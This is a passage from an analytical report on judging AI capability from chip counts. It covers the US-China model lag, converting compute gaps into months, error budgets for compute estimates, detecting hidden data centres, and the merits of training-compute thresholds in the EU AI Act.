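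Some critics think these estimates understate China's lag, and others think they overstate it. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials had taken comfort in a lead of six to 12 months until Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of website coding. According to Flanders-China, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months.

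The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Percentages like these are hard to interpret because scores bunch together as models approach full marks.

Others think released models make China look closer to the United States than it is. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), said in January that the gap might be widening, because American companies had many unreleased models (eWeek). Chinese labs can hold models back too, but they have less reason to if their reputation depends on catching up.

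CAISI's method gives better evidence of general capability than a developer's own benchmarks or a single coding contest, but its eight-month figure predates Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. In late 2026, a lag of three to seven months seems more likely, nearer three on widely used public tests and nearer seven on private tests and in cybersecurity.

### Converting a compute gap into months

A compute gap can be converted into the time since the leader had as much compute as the follower has now:

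months = 12 × ln(compute gap) / ln(yearly growth of the leader's compute)

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a tenfold gap corresponds to about 20 months of growth (12 × ln 10 / ln 4). OpenAI's actual growth gives a similar figure of 19 months, since it passed 174,000 H100e, a tenth of its fleet at the end of 2025, around May 2024.

The result depends on how fast computing power grows. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The computing power sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, by about 2.5-fold a year.

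| Compute gap | Months at 4× a year | Months at 3.3× | Months at 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| 7× | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| 10× | 20 | 23 | 30 |
| 30× | 29 | 34 | 45 |
| 100× | 40 | 46 | 60 |

The leading developer's own growth rate is the right one for comparing labs, since much of the world's compute goes to other uses.

All these periods are much longer than the measured lags. A follower with the compute that OpenAI had 20 months ago can build a better model than OpenAI could then, because it can use much of what the field has learned since.

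The index can be used to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Ten times the compute adds 12 points, so a leader whose training runs grow fourfold a year gains about 7 points a year from compute. The frontier has gained 14 points a year, so about half of its progress must come from better methods. A follower with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods lacks only the gains from compute, which is why the earlier estimate of its lag was 10 months rather than 20.

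The same calculation gives 10 points, or about nine months, for the sevenfold gap in chips between the United States and China. This is close to the seven and eight months that Epoch AI and CAISI measured, but the match is misleading because no single lab has all of a country's chips.

Lin's range for the compute gap between labs, ten to a hundred times, predicts a lag of 10 to 21 months. Chinese labs are therefore catching up faster than their own compute predicts. Using only the best Chinese lab doesn't explain this, because the American leader is also the best of several labs.

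An eight-month lag corresponds to about a sixfold gap in effective compute. If the gap between labs is thirtyfold, the follower has to make up the remaining factor of five. By the estimates used earlier for Kimi K3, using a larger share of its chips for final training runs could contribute a factor of 2.4, and distillation another 3. Together they give 7.2, which is enough in this case. It would not be enough for a hundredfold gap, or for a thirtyfold gap with a lag of only three months, which would require a factor of about 15. If the three-month lag is accurate, the leading Chinese labs either have more chips than outsiders think or are unusually efficient.

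A government could also pool different companies' chips for one training run. A tenth of the compute inside China, running for 90 days at 30% utilisation, could perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 20 times the training compute of GPT-4 and close to the speculative estimate for Grok 4. Pooling would be hard to organise because the chips belong to competing companies and are in many places, but a national chip count cannot rule out a Chinese training run of that size.

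### Countries with many chips but no leading model

In November 2025, the United States authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and HUMAIN of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each (Soliman 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). Buying the full amount would give each company about 88,000 H100e, at roughly 2.5 H100e per chip. That is more than twice the fleet assumed earlier for Moonshot, and enough to perform 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, about the estimated training compute of GPT-4.5.

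Neither country has produced a leading model. In data that Poleg compiled from Epoch AI, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. The data omit models whose compute no one has estimated, but a frontier model from a third country would be hard to miss.

Timing is part of the explanation, because a permit to buy chips comes before a running data centre. Control over the chips also matters. The Middle East Institute expects the Gulf to become a third major centre of computing capacity, but one commercially and technically aligned with American firms and adding to American capacity. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes the 2024 partnership between Microsoft and G42 as an important step in that relationship. Chips that Gulf companies rent to American developers help train American models, just as chips owned by Microsoft and Amazon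 do.

The Gulf states probably also lack a large group of researchers who have already trained frontier models. Meta had far more chips than either country and still fell behind until it hired such people. Money can attract researchers too, but they need time to build methods, data and experience from failed experiments. *AI Oases* (Fort and Mulani, 2025) calls both countries pivotal actors in the race for frontier AI. That description fits their role as hosts and investors better than their record as developers.

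The French company Mistral released a model in May 2025 that scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, 12 points below OpenAI's o3 from the month before. That is about the gap expected from a tenfold difference in training compute. The United States and China have 82% of the world's AI compute, and France has some part of the remaining 18%.

A country's chip total depends heavily on how analysts assign chips. The Johor cluster is in Malaysia, but Oracle runs it and ByteDance uses it, so a count by location would credit Malaysia with a large AI capability that it doesn't have. The same problem arises in the United States, where Chinese companies can legally build data centres and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues.

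### Whether the gap is narrowing

Two measurements suggest that open models are getting closer to closed ones. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found recent open models four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. By Raschka's measure, the lag when the weights were released fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

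*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and uses different tests for each. In each new era, open models took half as long to match the first closed model as they had in the previous era. This is evidence that methods spread faster than before, but it covers only three eras, and the leaders keep improving while others catch up with the leaders' first model.

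However, Edwards and Emberson recently found that the average lag of open models had grown slightly, from three months in their October 2025 analysis to four. The gap in index points can also widen while the lag in months stays constant. A seven-month lag equaled 3.5 points when the frontier gained 6 points a year, but it equals about 8 points at the current pace.

The lag between the best Chinese models and the best released American ones probably shrank by a few months between 2025 and late 2026. The evidence that the gap in capability points also narrowed is much weaker.

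Chinese companies will find it hard to close the compute gap with their own money. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. American export policy could matter even more. The Institute for Progress calculated that the United States would acquire 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if Washington blocked all chip exports to China and smuggling stopped. If Washington instead approved sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip designed for that market, the ratio would fall below four.

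Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects the ratio between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms. The months in brackets assume equally good methods, 12 index points for ten times the compute and a frontier that gains 14 points a year:

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if China expands chip production successfully | 2030, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
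| Lets Chinese firms rent from US cloud companies | 7× (9 months) | 3× (5 months) | 5× (7 months) |
| Enforces strict controls on chips and rentals | 12× (11 months) | 5× (7 months) | 17× (13 months) |

Under strict controls, China's success or failure in making chips changes the predicted lag in 2030 by almost six months. A change in American policy shifts the lag by as much if Chinese production stays weak, but by only about two months if production expands.

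Epoch AI is pessimistic about that expansion and expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. In 2028, Nvidia should have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as Huawei, and get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these differences would leave Huawei with about 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory, it would reach only about 11%.

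## Judging what a chip estimate is worth

A forecast that starts from a chip count picks up error at every step, but much more at some steps than at others. The number of chips a well-known lab has is much less uncertain than how well it uses them, but when an actor conceals its chips, the count can be just as uncertain as how well they are used.

### An error budget

An error budget expresses every source of error in the same unit, so an analyst can see which ones matter. The steps from chips to effective compute multiply together, so powers of ten are a convenient unit. An error of a factor of ten counts as 1, and a factor of two counts as 0.30.

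Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind's chips spans a factor of 2.5, or 0.40 powers of ten. A 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide in a normal distribution, so the standard deviation is 0.12. The same method gives the other entries:

| Source of error | Evidence | Standard deviation, in powers of ten | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable chips | Interval for Google DeepMind | 0.12 | 3% |
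| Share of R&D spending for final runs | 9.6%, 12.3% and 22.6% at three companies | 0.19 | 8% |
| Utilisation | 15% to 35% in pre-training | 0.14 | 4% |
| Capability per unit of training compute | 41-fold spread between models in the 809-model regression | 0.63 | 85% |

If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

total = √(0.12² + 0.19² + 0.14² + 0.63²) ≈ 0.68

The 80% range for effective compute therefore extends a factor of 7.5 in each direction. A perfect count of DeepMind's chips would only reduce that factor to 7.3.

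Some of these inputs are weak, because three companies are a tiny sample and the 41-fold spread leaves out reasoning models. If flagship models vary half as much as others, the total falls to 0.41, but efficiency still accounts for 58% of the variance and the chip count for only 9%. An analyst studying a known lab would therefore learn more from the scores of its earlier models, which indicate its efficiency, than from a better chip count.

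Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (a total that matches Epoch AI's sales figure in H100e) to the companies that own them. They expect that analysts could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

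Suppose an analyst has good reason to think that an actor has a secret cluster, and is 90% sure that it contains between 10,000 and 1 million H100e. The standard deviation of the count is then 0.61 orders of magnitude, about the same as for efficiency. Uncertainty about the count accounts for 45% of the variance, or 70% if flagships vary half as much as other models. If the analyst could count the hidden chips as precisely as DeepMind's, the error factor would halve, from 15 to 7.5.

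### Updating a belief about who leads

Suppose an analyst thinks developers A and B are equally likely to have the better model, then learns that A used more training compute. The earlier formula for reversals, which uses the spread in efficiency between models, also gives the chance that A leads:

chance that A leads = Φ(log10(compute ratio) / 0.89)

A has a 58% chance of leading with 1.5 times the compute, 70% with three times, and 87% with ten times.

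These figures rest on the same assumptions as before: normal, independent variation in efficiency on a logarithmic scale, and developers that are equally efficient on average. They also assume that the analyst knows the ratio of training compute exactly. Someone who has only estimates of usable chips must add the other errors in the budget for both developers:

| What the analyst knows | 1.5× | 3× | 10× |
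|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 58% | 70% | 87% |
| Usable chips only | 57% | 69% | 85% |
| Training compute, if flagships vary half as much | 65% | 86% | 99% |
| Usable chips only, if flagships vary half as much | 62% | 79% | 96% |

Knowing the training compute adds only a point or two in the main case, but up to seven points if flagships are more alike.

An analyst who starts with a probability other than 50% that A leads can update it using odds. A threefold advantage in training compute multiplies the odds that A leads by about 2.4. If the analyst had given A a 30% chance because B's last model was better, the odds rise from 0.43 to about 1, which is a probability of about 50%. This is correct only if the earlier evidence is independent of the compute ratio. The performance of B's last model partly reflects B's chips, so the calculation counts some of the same evidence twice.

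### Which questions chips can answer

A chip count is most useful for judging whether an actor can train at the frontier at all. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the speculative estimate for Grok 4, would take about 217,000 H100s for 90 days at 16-bit speed and 30% utilisation. To rule out such a run, an analyst should make assumptions that favour the actor, such as a full year of training, 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. The run would then take about 16,000 H100s.

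An actor with fewer chips than that almost certainly did not train such a model on its own hardware. An actor with more than 217,000 could have done so, and for an actor between the two figures, whether it could have depends on how it trains. An actor below the lower figure might still have an equally capable model, through better methods or distillation.

Chips also largely determine how many copies of a model an actor can run, regardless of the developer's training efficiency. Generating a token with a model that has 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. At 10% of its 8-bit peak speed, an H100 generates about 990 tokens a second, enough for 20 AI agents that each write 50 tokens a second. A fleet of 100,000 H100s could therefore run about 2 million such agents. Varying utilisation from 5% to 20% gives a range of 1 to 4 million, which is much narrower than the range for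 capability. However, a count in H100e ignores differences in memory between chips.

Predicting how quickly a developer can test new ideas is harder, though still easier than predicting the size of its next model. According to Denain and Wu's figures, final training runs take between 10% and 23% of R&D spending, a more than twofold range. That leaves 77% to 90% for everything else, which varies by a factor of less than 1.2. Uncertainty about the share spent on final runs therefore hardly affects an estimate of the compute available for experiments.

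Estimating the R&D compute itself is harder. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's at about 900,000 H100e at the end of 2025. For Google DeepMind, it looked at a line in Alphabet's accounts that mostly covers shared AI research. That line came to almost $17 billion in 2025, which weakly suggests that DeepMind used around 1 million H100e for R&D. DeepMind probably pays less than $1 per H100e-hour, because it uses Google's own chips and pays no cloud company's profit margin, so it can run more experiments per dollar than OpenAI. But no one has reliably measured how much extra progress more experiments bring.

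Chip estimates are almost useless for deciding which of two actors with similar holdings leads in capability. A 1.5-fold chip advantage raises the probability that an actor leads from 50% to only 58%, and the rank correlation between chips and capability among the five US labs ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 depending on the month.

Chip estimates are also poor evidence about a particular dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems. Moonshot's score on a hacking test more than doubled in three months, even though the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. A developer's choice of data can change a skill like this much faster than its chip stock grows. Chips matter more for the scale of possible harm, since an actor with a dangerous model needs them to run many copies.

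If an actor has few known chips, a chip count can rule out a large secret training run, provided that the actor has no secret data centre. Nearly every leading lab, however, has enough chips to train a larger model than it has released, because a final training run uses so little of a large fleet. A more accurate count cannot show whether a lab has secretly trained such a model.

### Finding hidden data centres

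The smaller a data centre is, the less it stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten examined what outsiders could detect at different sizes. The training figures below assume 16-bit speed and 30% utilisation:

| Hidden chips (H100e) | Training possible in a year | How the site would look |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 × 10^23 FLOP | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | Has cooling units like those of hospitals and hotels |
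| 10,000 | 9 × 10^25 FLOP | Has unusually large cooling equipment for a small building |
| 100,000 | 9 × 10^26 FLOP | Draws about as much power as a small power station supplies |

Satellites work well for finding data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e. In one test, software that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below it. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the amount of computing power that fits below this limit is rising. Ten megawatts would power about 6,900 H100s, or enough GB200s to provide about 12,100 H100e.

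Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 figure comes from a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

Analysts can also check a chip estimate against power records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, which would stand out on most electricity grids. But some aircraft carriers have reactors that can generate power on this scale, so a state could supply a secret site without using the grid. Analysts would then have to rely more on spies, leaks and whistleblowers. These sources can also reveal how a site uses its chips, which satellites and power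 records don't show.

These limits determine which proposed treaties outsiders could check. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a fixed size. The strictest, by Scher and colleagues, sets the threshold at 10^24 FLOP, while the two loosest, by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues, set it at 10^27 FLOP.

At the utilisation assumed above, a secret run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy about 107,000 H100s for a year, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding a site that large. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need only 107 H100s, which nobody could find from the outside. Scher and colleagues therefore propose moving chips into monitored buildings and tracking new ones from the factory.

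Tracking chips is feasible because few companies make the essential parts and equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips and only one makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists this concentration as one of four properties that make compute easier to govern. The others are that outsiders can detect compute, suppliers can deny it to particular users, and regulators can measure it. But tracking new chips doesn't cover the ones an actor already has, and better algorithms keep reducing the number it needs.

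### Compute thresholds in law

Some governments already use training compute to decide which AI models need closer attention. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The rules for AI models became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

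Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model lacks dangerous capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a higher reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the order is no longer in force.

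Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds are likely to fail because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Nobody has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations rather than some other number. Small models often beat much larger ones, as when Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Parameter count is an imperfect measure of training compute, since a developer can train a small model on far more text, but the wide variation in efficiency between models still supports Hooker's argument that the link is uncertain.

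In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) agree that compute is a crude measure of risk but defend it as a first filter. A developer can estimate a run's compute before training begins, when no one can yet test the model. Cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the developer's data or code. A developer who deliberately uses less compute to stay under the threshold will usually get a worse model. Heim and Koessler would then use capability tests to determine which safeguards a model needs.

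Hooker, like the other side, wants regulators to combine compute with other measures, so the two sides disagree mainly about how often a filter based on compute will miss a dangerous model. Given the 41-fold spread, a model trained with a third of the threshold compute has about a 22% chance of outperforming the typical model at the threshold, and a model trained with a tenth has a 6% chance. A filter with these error rates is useful only if regulators can also act on models below the threshold.

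A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 takes about 4 × 10^23 three years later, so models as capable as those originally above the threshold can fall below it. Larger training runs also put more models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. A training run on Moonshot's reported cluster of 20,000 chips, if they were H200s, could pass the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in under three weeks.

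Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Hooker proposes a threshold that automatically follows a percentile of each year's models. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would also release models from scrutiny just because others had become larger, even if their own risks had not changed. Heim and Koessler accept that there are reasons to raise or lower a threshold.

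Regular reviews seem better than a fixed formula, because regulators could consider both the number of models and the test results. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose such reviews in a study for the Commission's research centre, included in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. They also propose that developers notify regulators when committing resources to pre-training.

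Regulators also need to decide which compute to count. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because later training usually added about 1% to the compute used in pre-training. The largest increase they knew of for a general-purpose model was 14%. The growth of reasoning training has undermined that argument. The EU's approach is now more sensible because it also counts later training and the compute used to generate synthetic data, although these are harder to measure.

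Even a complete count of training compute would miss performance gains after release. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the threshold could perform like one above it if its user spends enough compute on each answer. These gains have limits, since a model as weak as GPT-4 may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more inference. But regulators would have to test a particular model to learn how far a user can raise its performance.

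Epoch AI and its coauthors at Google DeepMind conclude that regulators could still use compute to decide which models to examine, because they can audit it and compare it across companies. They also suggest regulating whole organisations or particular uses of AI, which would make the exact FLOP count less important. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how courts and regulators might also use compute outside formal thresholds, as evidence of a system's risk under existing law.

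### How other evidence compares

Direct testing is the best evidence about a model that outsiders can use. It measures capability directly, so the tester doesn't need to know the number of chips, the training compute or the developer's efficiency. But it requires access, and a narrow set of tests can mislead, as the gap between Kimi K3's published benchmarks and its results in government cybersecurity tests showed. Testing also reveals little about how soon a developer will have a better model.

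Job advertisements can show what a company is trying to do, which chips it uses and where it is building, but not how many chips it has. Wu and colleagues found that ByteDance wanted engineers to speed up inference with Nvidia's software and, in another post, gave preference to people who knew Huawei and Cambricon chips. DeepSeek was hiring for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Z.ai said in an advertisement that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips, but that model has only 16 billion parameters, probably 10 to 100 times fewer than Z.ai's largest. Wu and colleagues found nothing about renting compute abroad.

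The price a company charges per token can limit the plausible size of its model. In the earlier example, an H100 generates about 3.6 million tokens an hour with a model that has 100 billion active parameters. At $1.70 an hour, that costs about $0.48 per million tokens, or $0.95 at 5% utilisation and $0.24 at 20%. If a company charges much less, its model probably has fewer active parameters, its chips are cheaper or it is selling at a loss. A high price is less informative because it may reflect strong demand or a lack of competition.

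A technical publication can replace several steps in the chain. DeepSeek's report on V3 let anyone calculate the model's training compute without counting the company's chips, but Moonshot's report on Kimi K3 left out too much for the same calculation. Publications also reveal new methods, though developers choose what to publish and which benchmark results to highlight.

Different kinds of evidence are most useful together when their errors have different causes. Estimates based on a chip count or a cloud bill can both be wrong about how a lab divides its compute, but testing its model does not require knowing that division. When a good test disagrees with a forecast from chips, the test is better evidence about the current model, and the analyst can use the disagreement to revise the estimate of the developer's efficiency.

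### Reporting an estimate

A useful report states the question first, because the same chip count can support a confident answer to one question and almost none to another. It also keeps measured quantities separate from assumptions. The example below uses only what the compute estimates for December 2025 imply, without any benchmark scores from the two companies:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Will OpenAI or Anthropic have the more capable model in mid-2026? |
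| Date and unit | December 31, 2025; usable compute in H100e, by 8-bit peak speed |
| Estimates, with 90% intervals | OpenAI 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million); Anthropic 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) |
| Main evidence | OpenAI's disclosed power capacity; OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Upper limit on training | Anthropic's whole fleet for 90 days, at 16-bit speed and 30% utilisation: 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
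| Assumptions | Equally good methods; equal shares of chips for training; 12 index points per tenfold increase in compute; flagships vary half as much as other models |
| Forecast | OpenAI 2 index points ahead (80% range: 7 behind to 11 ahead) |
| Probability | 61% that OpenAI leads |
| Confidence | High that both can train frontier models; low about which one leads |
| What would change the estimate | Tests of a new model, a large rental contract, or evidence that one company trains more efficiently |
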